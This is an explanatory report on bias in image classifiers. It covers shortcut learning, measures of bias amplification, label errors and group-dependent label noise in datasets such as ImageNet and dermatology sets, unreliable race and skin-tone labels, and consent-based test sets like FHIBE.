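*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In one test, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape partly indicated the label. When the circle was larger, a standard image classifier relied on it too much, even if the square was the better indicator. This may explain why classifiers so often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of the picture than the object does. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on birds shown against the "wrong" background.

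They also derived a formula for a simplified network with one hidden layer, under several approximations. The network relies more on whichever feature has the larger product

a × μ

where a is how strongly the feature appears in the input, and μ is how far apart it places the two labels. For illustration, give the bird a = 1 and μ = 2, so that the bird alone would yield the right label 98% of the time. Give the background a = 2 and μ = 1.5, so that it alone would be right 93% of the time. The products are 2 and 3, and the network leans towards the background although it is the worse guide. In a purely linear model, availability makes no such difference.

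Recent theoretical work supports this. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for a small network, that a simple shortcut suppresses a more complex true feature when the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks early in training learn the features that vary most across the raw images, often colour or background.

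More data can help, but only under certain conditions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description, in bits, is

cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per image

where N is the number of images, and the extra bits are the price of a rule that predicts imperfectly. Take an invented example in which the background rule costs 1,000 bits plus 0.3 per image, and the bird rule costs 10,000 bits plus 0.05 per image. The background rule is cheaper up to 36,000 images, and the bird rule is cheaper beyond that. If the background predicted the label better and cost only 0.1 extra bits per image, the switch would come at 180,000 images. If it predicted the label perfectly, the switch would never come.

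The effect of adding images therefore depends on how many exceptions to the shortcut they contain. Marty and colleagues add that with still more data, a learner may switch from the true feature to complicated cues that work only in the places where the training images came from. They tested the theory on coloured digits with small watermarks, and the networks switched features in the predicted order.

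### Skewed labels in Open Images

Real collections contain correlations much stronger than those in Waterbirds. The Economist's *Demographic skews in training data create algorithmic errors* (2021) analysed ImageNet and Open Images, a large public collection from Google. In Open Images, the label "marriage" was 100 times more frequent in images of women than of men. Across the two collections, men were unusually likely to appear as skilled workers, while images of women disproportionately contained swimwear or underwear.

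Some skews reflect the world, but about as many men as women get married, so a hundredfold difference must come largely from which pictures people put online, which of those the collection included, and how they were labelled.

Only 30 to 40% of the photographs in these collections showed women, but balancing that share would not remove the skew. Doubling the number of pictures of women while keeping the same mix of labels would still leave "marriage" 100 times more frequent among them. For a model trained on such data, a woman's presence is strong evidence for "marriage", and a picture of a groom on his own belongs to a rare group.

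### When predictions exaggerate the data

A model trained on skewed data may produce predictions that are even more skewed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, called this bias amplification and proposed a way to measure it. For each label, they calculated

bias towards women = pictures of women with the label / pictures of women or men with the label

once from the training data and once from the model's predictions on new images. Amplification is the second figure minus the first, for whichever sex has more than half of the pictures. In one of their datasets, women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the predictions, an amplification of 0.18.

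The average amplification was 0.050 across 212 activities and 0.036 across 66 kinds of object in COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs. It was larger where the training data were more skewed, averaging 0.081 for objects that appeared with one sex at least 70% of the time.

A model can amplify a stereotype even when the statistics it has learned are accurate. For example, 66 of 100 pictures of people cooking might show women, and in half the pictures of each sex the person might be too small or blurred to tell which sex they are. A model with no other clues makes the fewest mistakes by answering "woman" for all 50 unclear pictures. Each guess is reasonable on its own, but with the 33 women it recognises in the clear pictures, the model labels 83 of the 100 people as women instead of 66. (The numbers are invented, apart from the 66%.)

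*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identifies three faults in the measure. One is that it counts only positive correlations, so it can miss a model that wrongly withholds a label from a group. Another is that it does not account for how common each group is overall. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, and men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens. The measure therefore treats ovens as a male object, although men are less common in those pictures than in the dataset as a whole. When the model predicted even fewer men with ovens, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

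The third fault is that the measure does not separate predicting an object from a person's sex from predicting a person's sex from an object. Men made up 70% of the people with keyboards in the training data and 83% in the predictions. The model too often predicted "man" when there was a keyboard, but it predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men. Fixing this would mean changing how the model predicts sex, or not having it predict sex at all.

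Wang and Russakovsky's replacement measures the directions separately. To see whether a person's sex influences the predicted label, it compares

P(model predicts the label | sex) − P(label is correct | sex)

and counts an increase as amplification if the label and that sex go together more often than chance, or a decrease if they go together less often. A second version swaps the roles of label and sex. When the researchers covered up the people in COCO images, the old measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as if hiding people made the model more biased. The new one showed that sex had less influence on the predicted objects, while objects had more influence on the predicted sex.

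Wang and Russakovsky removed nearly all of the amplification that the original measure had found in COCO by simply moving the model's decision threshold. The model had answered "man" for 75.6% of people, when 71.2% were men. Moving the threshold so that the shares matched reduced amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while a more complex algorithm that Zhao and colleagues had designed to correct amplification only reduced it to 0.021. This suggests that much of the original finding came from the model predicting the more common sex too often, though the measure's faults mean it can't rule out stereotypes about particular objects.

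Even the corrected measure assumes the labels are correct. A model that exactly reproduces a hundredfold skew scores zero. That is fine if the labels are right and the skew is real, but not if the labels are biased. Newer measures keep the idea but change what they compare. *DPA* (2024) uses how well the attribute predicts the label and vice versa, and *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends directional measurement to image captions. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) measures how much a model's predictions reveal about a person's sex, and points out that features that stand in for sex can cause bias even in artificially balanced data.

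### When amplification occurs

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images, a change that a model can easily recognise. In one experiment, they inverted 20% of the images with one label and 80% of those with the other, then trained a model to predict the label. Bias amplification was strongest early in training. The model soon did well on images that fitted the correlation, but it did very badly on the rest and improved on them only slowly.

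The researchers then swapped the two tasks, so that the model had to predict whether the colours were inverted, while the content of the image defined the group. Early in training, the model's predictions were less skewed than the data. In another experiment, they blended two photographs, one of which determined the label and the other the group. The model amplified the skew only when the group photograph was more visible than the label photograph.

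The deciding condition, then, is that the group is easier to recognise than the label. This is probably true of many labels that describe people. A person's sex is often easy to recognise from their face, but telling a doctor from a nurse may depend on a badge or an instrument.

The smallest and largest models amplified bias more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suspect that small models can learn only the easier feature, while large ones learn both and use the group to become more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training images reduced amplification. These experiments used two groups, two labels and mostly artificial correlations, so the direction of the effects is more likely to hold in real products than their size.

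### Finding shortcuts nobody has listed

Worst-group accuracy reveals a shortcut only if someone has already recorded it as a group label. A photograph can contain many possible shortcuts, and experiments with the UrbanCars dataset have shown that suppressing a known one can make a model rely more on another. Several methods from 2026 therefore search for shortcuts without using group labels.

One approach is to search the training data for possible shortcuts. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write keywords for each image. It flags a keyword for a label if images with the keyword have the label more often than images in general. From the flagged keywords, it picks the one with the highest mutual information, meaning that knowing whether the keyword applies removes the most uncertainty about the label. The second step is needed because a keyword such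 as "snow" that occurs in a single image would pass the first test but barely reduce that uncertainty. In a set of faces labelled young or old, the method picked "woman" for the label "young".

But a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. Vitry and colleagues' method examines a trained classifier using only ordinary labels and the classifier's mistakes. It breaks down the encoder's output for small patches of images into about ten recurring patterns, such as feathers or open sea. For each mistake, it calculates which small change to the embedding would push the answer towards the correct label. A pattern is suspect if these corrections tend to add it to waterbirds that the classifier missed and remove it from landbirds that it called waterbirds. The corrections change feathers much less, because most waterbirds have the features of a waterbird whether or not the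 classifier got them right.

On Waterbirds, the high-scoring patterns consistently showed backgrounds. The method was less successful on CelebA, where no pattern had a correlation above 0.4 with sex. Vitry and colleagues suggest that small patches may not capture something as general as sex. Suppressing the top patterns still raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by up to 10.4 percentage points, so these patterns evidently contributed to the mistakes.

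Image search has no correct labels, so its bias can't be measured by counting mistakes. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) rank a set of images by how well they match a query and use another model to caption them all. They then compare how often each thing mentioned in the captions occurs among the top results and in the whole set. When they searched the FairFace photographs for "person" with a vision-language model called AIMv2, Asian women were overrepresented among the top results by 18.7 percentage points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3. Of the 15 associations that they could check on a second set of faces, 14 went in the same direction.

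The captioning model may be biased too. If it mentions something in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't, then

measured difference = (α − β) × true difference

so its errors shrink the difference but do not reverse it, as long as α is greater than β. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, for example, a true difference of 20 points shows up as 12. The formula assumes that the error rates are the same among the top results as in the whole set. That may fail if, say, the top results are sharper portraits in which the captioning model notices smiles more often.

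None of these methods can separate illegitimate associations from legitimate ones. *BiasEdit* excludes the label's own name from the keywords, but "webbed feet" could pass both of its tests for "waterbird", even though webbed feet are part of what makes a bird a waterbird. Someone still has to go through the list and decide which features are part of the label's intended meaning.

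## How wrong labels mislead both training and testing

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy gap and bias amplification all compare a model's answers with the labels in a dataset. People or software assigned those labels, often from the photograph alone, and some of the labels are wrong. A model learns mistakes from wrong labels in the training images, and wrong labels in the test images cause correct answers to be marked as errors.

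The damage wrong labels do depends on the kind of mistake. Some mistakes are random, as when a labeller accidentally clicks "cat" instead of "dog". Others are concentrated in one group. In an example from Communications of the ACM, labellers may call a woman in a lab coat a "nurse" more often than a "doctor" or a "chemist". Sometimes the list of labels is at fault, because it includes a category, such as "criminal", that nobody can judge from a photograph.

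Labelling mistakes do the least harm when they are random. If labellers swap 10% of "cat" and "dog" labels at random, nine in ten pictures of dogs still have the right label, and a model trained on enough pictures does best by answering "dog" for all of them. The harm is mainly in testing, where even a perfect classifier would appear only 90% accurate. Mistakes concentrated in one group are worse because a model can learn them. If labellers call most female doctors nurses, a model lowers its training loss by doing the same.

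### How an audit found errors in ten test sets

Checking every label by hand is too expensive for a large dataset, so auditors often use a model to pick out the suspicious ones. A common method comes from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). The auditor splits the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and has it score the images in the fourth. After four rounds, every image has scores from a model that did not see it in training. (A model might simply have memorised the wrong labels of its own training images.)

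The next step sets a threshold for each label j:

t_j = average score for label j among the images labelled j

An image with a different label is suspected of belonging to class j if its score for j is at least t_j, the average score for j among images labelled j. If it meets the threshold for several labels, the label with the highest score is used. For example, suppose that images labelled "dog" score 0.8 for "dog" on average. An image labelled "fox" that scores 0.85 for "dog" counts as a mislabelled dog. One that scores 0.7 does not, even if "dog" is the model's top answer, because its score is below that average.

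The auditor can estimate how often people label one thing as another by counting the suspected errors for each pair of labels. The auditor can also rank the suspected errors by how far the best alternative label's score exceeds the given label's score, and either delete them or show them to people.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied this method to ten widely used test sets, six of them image collections. They had five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, review each suspect label, and counted it as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a sample of the suspect labels.

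On average across the datasets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, which contains sketches. In ImageNet, 2,916 of 50,000 images, or 5.8%, were counted as errors. "Error" is a broad term here. In about half of those cases, most workers preferred the label the model had suggested. In another fifth, they thought both labels applied.

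The true rate for ImageNet is probably much higher. When experts spent about a minute on each image, they found problems with 16% of the labels that the method had not flagged, which suggests a total of around 20%.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on ImageNet as a whole, but it almost reversed their ranking on the images whose labels were corrected. There, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned regularities in the wrong labels. The corrected images made up 2.9% of the test. If they had made up 9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 overall.

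How the audit chose these images may explain part of the reversal. The suggested corrections for ImageNet came from a ResNet-50, so the corrected images are ones where that model's prediction differed from the label and people agreed with the prediction. This selection favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, and perhaps similar models. The stable ranking on the full test is better evidence that ordinary comparisons between models remain reliable when a few per cent of labels are wrong.

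Wrong labels may make comparisons between groups unreliable. If 3.3% of all labels are wrong, the rate could be as high as 33% in a group that makes up a tenth of the images, if all the errors are in that group.

### When labellers miss more in one group

Label noise is group-dependent if the probability

P(recorded label = j | true label = i, group = g)

differs between groups. Confident learning assumes something simpler, which *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) treats as a separate kind of noise: mistakes depend only on the true label. Under that assumption, a leopard is more likely to end up as a "jaguar" than as a "bathtub", but no leopard is at greater risk than another.

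Suppose two groups have 10,000 patients each, and 1,000 in each group are ill. Labellers miss 50 of the ill patients in group A and 300 in group B, and never record a healthy patient as ill. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom a classifier marks as ill, but a tester can only compute it for the patients *recorded* as healthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients recorded as healthy | 50 | 300 |
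| All patients recorded as healthy | 9,050 | 9,300 |
| Apparent false positive rate of a perfect classifier | 0.55% | 3.2% |
| Apparent false positive rate of a classifier that copies the labellers | 0% | 0% |
| Ill patients whom the copying classifier misses | 5% | 30% |

The perfect classifier seems to raise false alarms about six times as often in group B, although it makes no mistakes. The classifier that copies the labellers seems flawless but misses 300 ill people in group B. The copy would also score better in standard training on these labels.

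Suppose a regulator requires equal false positive rates, which is part of a fairness rule called equalised odds. To bring the perfect classifier's apparent rate in group B down to 0.55%, an engineer would have to let it flag only 51 of the 300 ill patients whom the labellers missed. Nobody knows which patients those are, so if the labellers missed people at random, the classifier would have to stop flagging about 830 of the 1,000 ill patients in group B. The engineer could instead raise the rate in group A by making the classifier flag about 240 healthy people there. Either change makes the perfect classifier less accurate, while the model that copies the labellers already meets the requirement.

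*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives a similar example with a different rule, which requires the classifier to find the same share of recorded positives in both groups. One group's labels were correct, but 70% of the other group's true negatives were recorded as positive. Imposing the rule cut the classifier's accuracy on the correctly labelled group from 100% to 50%. In another example, the classifier met the rule by finding 50% of the recorded positives in each group, but it found 50% of the true positives in one group and 67% in the other.

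### Skin disease on light and dark skin

Dermatology provides a real example similar to that of the invented patients. Many skin disease models learned from labels that dermatologists assigned by looking at a photograph, without a biopsy or the patient's history. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested the accuracy of such labels in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They collected 656 photographs of skin lesions that Stanford clinics had biopsied, and matched patients with light and dark skin by diagnosis, age and sex as closely as they could. Three dermatologists then judged from each photograph whether the lesion was malignant, and their majority judgment served as the label.

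The dermatologists recognised 72% of the malignant lesions on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. If a developer had used their answers as labels, the dataset would have listed 28% of the cancers on light skin and 41% of those on dark skin as benign. Each group had fewer than 50 malignant lesions, so the difference is about six lesions and could partly be chance. For common diseases alone, the difference was much larger, at 93% on light skin and 62% on dark skin.

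The dermatologists' ratings of photograph quality did not differ significantly between the two groups, so poor photographs are not an obvious explanation. Daneshjou and colleagues mention colour balance, the difficulty of photographing redness on dark skin, and teaching materials that show few dark-skinned patients.

They also tested three existing AI models, which all did worse on dark skin. One of them, DeepDerm, recognised 69% of malignant lesions on light skin and 23% on dark skin. Wrong labels can't be the whole reason, because one of the models was trained on the HAM10000 dataset, in which biopsies had confirmed every malignant lesion, and it had a gap too. Its AUC was 0.72 on light skin and 0.57 on dark skin. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The HAM10000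 images came mostly from white patients.

Training this model further on the biopsy-confirmed Stanford pictures brought the two figures to 0.74 and 0.77. The new pictures had both reliable labels and more varied skin, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

Later work found a smaller typical gap. In the meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, the pooled AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) also found that skin tone had a small effect on the Stanford pictures, and asks whether differences in the mix of diseases affect a model's performance in use more than skin tone does.

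*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit of the labels in SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs that dermatology experts labelled for 48 individual signs of disease, such as scaling and redness. Before the main analysis, the researchers removed near-duplicates, which an independent audit in 2025 had found many of in the collection that the photographs came from. They then compared light and dark skin within the same disease, so that differences in which diseases people had would not distort the result.

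The odds that a picture had the label for redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. For example, if 60% of the pictures of a disease on light skin had the label, about 20% of those on dark skin would. Labels for darkened and lightened patches were more common on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Labels for two signs that don't depend on colour showed no clear difference between dark and light skin.

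A model trained on these labels repeated the pattern on new pictures, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness, even though it was not given the patients' skin type. It behaved much like the hypothetical classifier that copies the labellers.

Li and colleagues can't prove that the labellers overlooked redness. They checked for mentions of it in captions that other dermatologists had reviewed, but the comparison covered only 109 images and was inconclusive. Those dermatologists had also seen the same photographs, so they may have missed the redness too. Darkened patches are more common after inflammation in darker skin, so the pattern for those patches may be partly real. For redness, oversight is the more plausible explanation because surrounding pigment can mask it.

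### Categories that no labeller can get right

The dermatology examples have right answers, even if they are hard to see, but some categories have none that a photograph could show. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a 1980s catalogue of English words. *Seeing the Unseen* (Jin, 2022) summarises a 2019 investigation in which the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen found that the categories for people contained outdated social assumptions, such as placing "bisexual" under "sensualist". An app called ImageNet Roulette, which used these categories to label faces, labelled people as criminals and applied racial slurs to them.

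According to a September 2019 Artforum report that Jin cites, ImageNet responded by removing 600,000 photographs. Removing such categories is better than relabelling the pictures, because no labeller can tell from a face whether someone has committed a crime. Confident learning would not help either. If labellers consistently apply "criminal" to people of a certain appearance, a model will learn to predict the same label, and the method will flag few of those labels as errors.

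Deleting a category does not change models already trained on it or copies of the dataset that other people have downloaded. A developer can also still write "criminal" as a label for a vision-language model.

Harmless categories can be badly chosen too. ImageNet has two categories called "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, so a labeller may pick the wrong one without misjudging the picture. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet had the label "projectile", which is a correct description of a missile. Merging the categories, or allowing several labels per picture, would fix this with less work than checking the pictures again.

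### How reliable are labels for race and skin tone?

The group labels needed to measure an accuracy gap also contain mistakes, and for race it is not always clear what counts as a mistake.

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared four face datasets that sort people into Black, White, Asian and South Asian. They trained a classifier on each dataset's race labels and tested it on the other three datasets. The classifier trained on the BFW dataset matched 90% of BFW's own labels but only 72% of the labels in the other three. For the other classifiers, the drop was between 4 and 12 percentage points.

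Small samples could explain such a drop, since the test images may include kinds of faces that were missing from the training data. To test this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three and trained a classifier on each part. On average, classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different whole datasets did, despite having far fewer training images. The disagreement therefore seems to come largely from differences in how the datasets assign people to categories.

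Khan and Fu measured agreement among the classifiers using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black and 0.62 for faces labelled White. On small sets of 27 to 49 faces per ethnic group, the classifiers agreed strongly about Koreans (0.96), Icelanders (0.94) and Gambians (0.89), but much less about Ethiopians (0.58), Filipinos (0.47) and Baloch people (0.35). Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets agree on who is Black partly because they share a narrow stereotype, so high agreement does not mean that a category is sound.

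Skin tone labels can also be inaccurate. The most common scale is the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which *Gender Shades* used. Fitzpatrick designed it in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet treatment for people with white skin, and added the two darkest types only in 1988. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) measured the facial skin of 345 volunteers with a calibrated instrument and asked them the scale's standard questions. Fitzpatrick type was more closely related to the volunteers' race than to the measured lightness of their skin. Estimates of lightness from photographs were also unreliable, because they varied considerably between pictures of the same person unless the researchers controlled the camera and the surroundings.

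Noisy measurements can lead a study to misidentify the cause of a system's errors. Howard and colleagues simulated a face recognition system whose errors depended only on skin lightness. When they added noise to the lightness measurements, the statistical analysis could wrongly select race as the explanation. Race is correlated with lightness, so it still carried some of the information that the noisy measurements had lost.

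The scale's weakness matters less for *Gender Shades*, which groups skin types into "lighter" and "darker", because a one-step error changes a person's group only at the boundary between the two.

The newer Monk scale has ten tones and covers dark skin in more detail. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), trained labellers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated photographs of 19 people. For all but one person, the median rating was within one step of the rating by Ellis Monk, who created the scale. Labellers within a country agreed closely, but ratings differed systematically between countries. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India mostly placed one person between tones 3 and 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7.

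Individual ratings are less precise than the median. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), two labellers chose exactly the same Monk tone only 38.8% of the time, though they were within one step 88% of the time. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) found that the same person may rate the same image differently on another occasion. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per image instead of the usual three, with two from each of five regions, at least when the lighting is poor or unknown.

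Wrong group labels do the most harm when one group is small. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 images, a model errs on 1% of a group of 9,500 and on 20% of a group of 500. If 10% of the images in each group have the wrong group label, the recorded small group consists of 450 real members and 950 images from the large group. The model's measured error rate on this group is 7.1%, and the accuracy gap appears to be 6 percentage points instead of 19.

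Wrong group labels weaken repairs that rely on them in the same way. If a training method gives extra weight to images labeled as the small group, two thirds of that extra weight goes to images that actually belong to the large group. Mislabeling also undermines setting a separate threshold for each group and balancing a dataset by race. Repairs that don't use group labels avoid this problem, but testing whether they worked still requires group labels.

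### Cleaning labels and training around mistakes

Automatic cleaning needs no new information, but deleting every label that confident learning flags would throw out many correct ones. On average, only 51% of the labels it flagged in the ten test sets were wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, workers upheld 221 of the 275 flagged labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise found on CIFAR-10 that the images the method flagged did not match those that people found doubtful.

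The losses would tend to fall on unusual pictures. For example, the method flagged the correct label on a picture of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit. A model is trained on few such pictures, so it gives their true label a low score.

The same can happen to people from a rare group. Suppose a model treats being a woman as evidence for "nurse", and pictures labelled "nurse" score 0.7 for that label on average. The method will then flag a correctly labelled picture of a female doctor as a suspected error if it scores 0.75 for "nurse". If the auditor deletes the picture, the next model will have even fewer female doctors to learn from. The method's thresholds correct for differences between labels but not between groups with the same label.

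Li and colleagues found this kind of effect in the skin disease labels. Confident learning flagged "redness present" labels as possible errors three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, but flagged "redness absent" labels only about half as often. Accepting its suggestions would have strengthened the original pattern.

They also tested how well confident learning and two similar methods could find pictures that lacked the redness label although a caption mentioned redness. Confident learning had an AUC of 0.63, while a simple rule based only on how often SkinCon recorded redness for the pictured disease had an AUC of 0.72. The captions may favour that rule, since a dermatologist who has diagnosed a disease may mention redness out of habit. Still, a method for finding wrong labels should do better than a rule that doesn't use the image.

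Human review works better, as long as reviewers can see what the original labellers missed. If each of three labellers independently misses 30% of ill patients, a majority vote misses about 22%. If all three miss the same patients because the sign is faint in the photograph, the vote still misses 30%. The dermatologists in Daneshjou and colleagues' study missed 41% of malignant lesions on dark skin even after a majority vote. Correcting these mistakes requires evidence from outside the photograph, such as a biopsy. Better instructions may also help. Li and colleagues suggest telling labellers that redness on dark skin often looks violet or dusky.

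Another option is to leave the wrong labels in place and allow for them during training. Wang, Liu and Levy change the loss and the fairness rule so that, on average, the effects of the wrong labels cancel out. One version of their method requires the rate at which labellers make each mistake in each group, while another works without these rates. In their experiments, both accuracy and fairness improved.

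A similar correction for testing shows where this approach can fail. If labellers find a known share of ill patients and never record a healthy person as ill, then

ill patients flagged ≈ flagged patients recorded as ill / share of ill patients the labellers find

In group B of the invented case, that share is 70%. The perfect classifier flags 1,000 patients, 700 of whom the labellers recorded as ill. The formula gives 700 / 0.7 = 1,000 ill patients, which correctly implies no false positives. The classifier that copies the labellers flags only those 700, but the formula again gives 1,000 ill patients, more than the classifier flagged.

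The formula gives this impossible answer because it assumes that labellers are equally likely to miss an ill patient whether or not the classifier flags that patient. The copying classifier breaks this assumption because it misses exactly the people the labellers missed. For a real model that has learned only some of the labellers' mistakes, the formula would give a figure that is wrong but looks reasonable.

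Researchers also have to estimate the share of cases that labellers find, usually from a sample with independently confirmed diagnoses. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. The 59% that dermatologists found on dark skin is based on 48 malignant lesions, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

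## Why group-level errors are hard to measure and define

Some of the most harmful mistakes are too rare to appear in an ordinary test, even one with perfect labels. Suppose a photo app gives an insulting animal label to one in 100,000 photographs of people. A tester who tries it on 3,000 such photographs has a 97% chance of missing the mistake. But if users upload 100 million of them a day, the app makes the mistake about 1,000 times daily.

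### How many images it takes to rule out a rare error

If a model errs on a share r of images, the chance that it gets n independent test images right is (1 − r)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that a test without mistakes leaves open is the r that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly

r ≈ 3 / n

A system that makes no mistakes on 3,000 images could still have an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. To rule out an error rate of 1 in a million for one group, a tester needs about three million images of that group.

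Face matching is easier to test on a large scale because every pair of photographs is a comparison. One portrait each of 3,000 people makes about 4.5 million pairs. For its 2019 report on demographic effects, NIST compared two sets of about 442,000 images each, which gave 195 billion comparisons. But the pairs are not independent. If one man looks like many others, he can cause false matches in thousands of pairs, so 4.5 million pairs provide much less information than 4.5 million independent tests would. Conti and Clémençon argue that reliable conclusions about the fairness of face recognition require an estimate of the uncertainty in measured error rates, and their methods account for the overlap between pairs.

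### What happens when testers combine attributes

*Gender Shades* showed why testers should look at combinations such as darker-skinned women, but each added attribute makes the groups smaller. A test set of 10,000 images split by two sexes, five age bands and six skin types has 60 groups, with an average of 167 images each. A perfect score on 167 images is still consistent with a true error rate of 1.8%. Real groups are also uneven. If half the images show women, a tenth show people over 65 and a twentieth show the darkest skin type, and these traits are unrelated, only about 25 images show women over 65 with the darkest skin type. A perfect score on those 25 is consistent with a true error rate of 11%.

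When groups are small, accuracy gaps also appear by chance. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 5% on each of 60 groups, and each group has 167 images. The highest measured error rate will typically be around 9% and the lowest under 2%. The measured accuracy gap is then about 7 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

Sixty groups form 1,770 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level, about 88 of these pairs would seem to differ even if the system were equally accurate for every group. Testers can guard against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of comparisons. A difference then counts only if chance would produce one that large less than about 3 times in 100,000. This stricter test will miss many real gaps, especially in small groups.

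### Building a test set with consent

Most test sets of images of people come from the web. Their makers usually have to guess each person's sex, age or ancestry, and nobody asked the people in the pictures for permission. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe FHIBE, an alternative they built at Sony AI.

Three data vendors recruited people to submit up to ten photographs of themselves, preferably taken days apart, in different clothes and places. Participants signed consent forms, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. They can withdraw their pictures and keep the money.

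The first release contains 10,318 of 28,703 photographs. They show 1,981 people and come from 81 countries and areas, with 45% from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania. The researchers rejected 6,868 photographs because they were of poor quality or didn't meet the specifications, 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms, and 3,848 because they suspected that the sender was not the person in the picture. Photographs rejected for the last reason more often showed older people and people with lighter skin, so removing them changed the balance of groups. Xiang and colleagues speculate that higher pay for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, may have attracted fraud.

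The pictures cost nearly $308,500, or about $30 for each one published. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost another $450,000. At $30 each, three million pictures would cost $90 million.

Participants reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry, skin type and hairstyle, and described the scene. Professional annotators outlined faces, bodies and clothing, and marked 33 points on the body. These details help a tester find out which people a model does worse on and why.

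*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), an earlier test set from Meta, has more images but less information about each person. Its photographs come from an existing collection, and trained annotators labelled the people in them with 52 categories such as "guitarist" and "nurse". The annotators also judged each person's apparent age, gender presentation and skin tone, and such judgements are uncertain when made from photographs.

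| | FHIBE | FACET |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,318 | 31,702 |
| People | 1,981 | about 50,000 |
| Consent for use in testing AI | Yes | No |
| Source of group labels | Mostly the people themselves | Annotators |
| Groups by gender or pronoun, age and skin tone | 92 | 82 |
| Median images per group | 42 | 284 |

A system that made no errors on a group of median size could still have a true error rate of 7% for that group in FHIBE, or 1% in FACET. When Xiang and colleagues also divided people by 20 subregions of ancestry, FHIBE had 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. A system that got all nine right could still have a true error rate of 28%, and since participants contributed about six pictures each, the nine may show only two people. When the researchers compared the best-served and worst-served groups, they therefore used only groups with at least ten people and applied the Bonferroni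 correction.

### What FHIBE revealed

Xiang and colleagues ran existing models on eight tasks, including finding faces, matching them and outlining bodies. Differences were largest between groups that combined several attributes. Models tended to do best on younger people, lighter skin and Asian ancestry, and worst on older people, darker skin and African ancestry, but the pattern varied from model to model. One face detector, MTCNN, did best on women with light skin and African ancestry, while another, RetinaFace, did worst on men with the same skin type and ancestry. (The researchers grouped people by pronouns, so "women" here means people who use "she".)

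The detailed annotations suggested causes that a split by sex or skin tone would not reveal. RetinaFace detected women's faces more reliably than men's partly because it was less reliable on bald heads. Three face matchers were less accurate on women, and the researchers traced this to greater variety in women's hairstyles. Hairstyle may be the missing variation that explains why training on equal numbers of men and women did not close the gap. The finding also suggests making matchers less sensitive to changes in hairstyle, which is a more specific fix than collecting more pictures of women.

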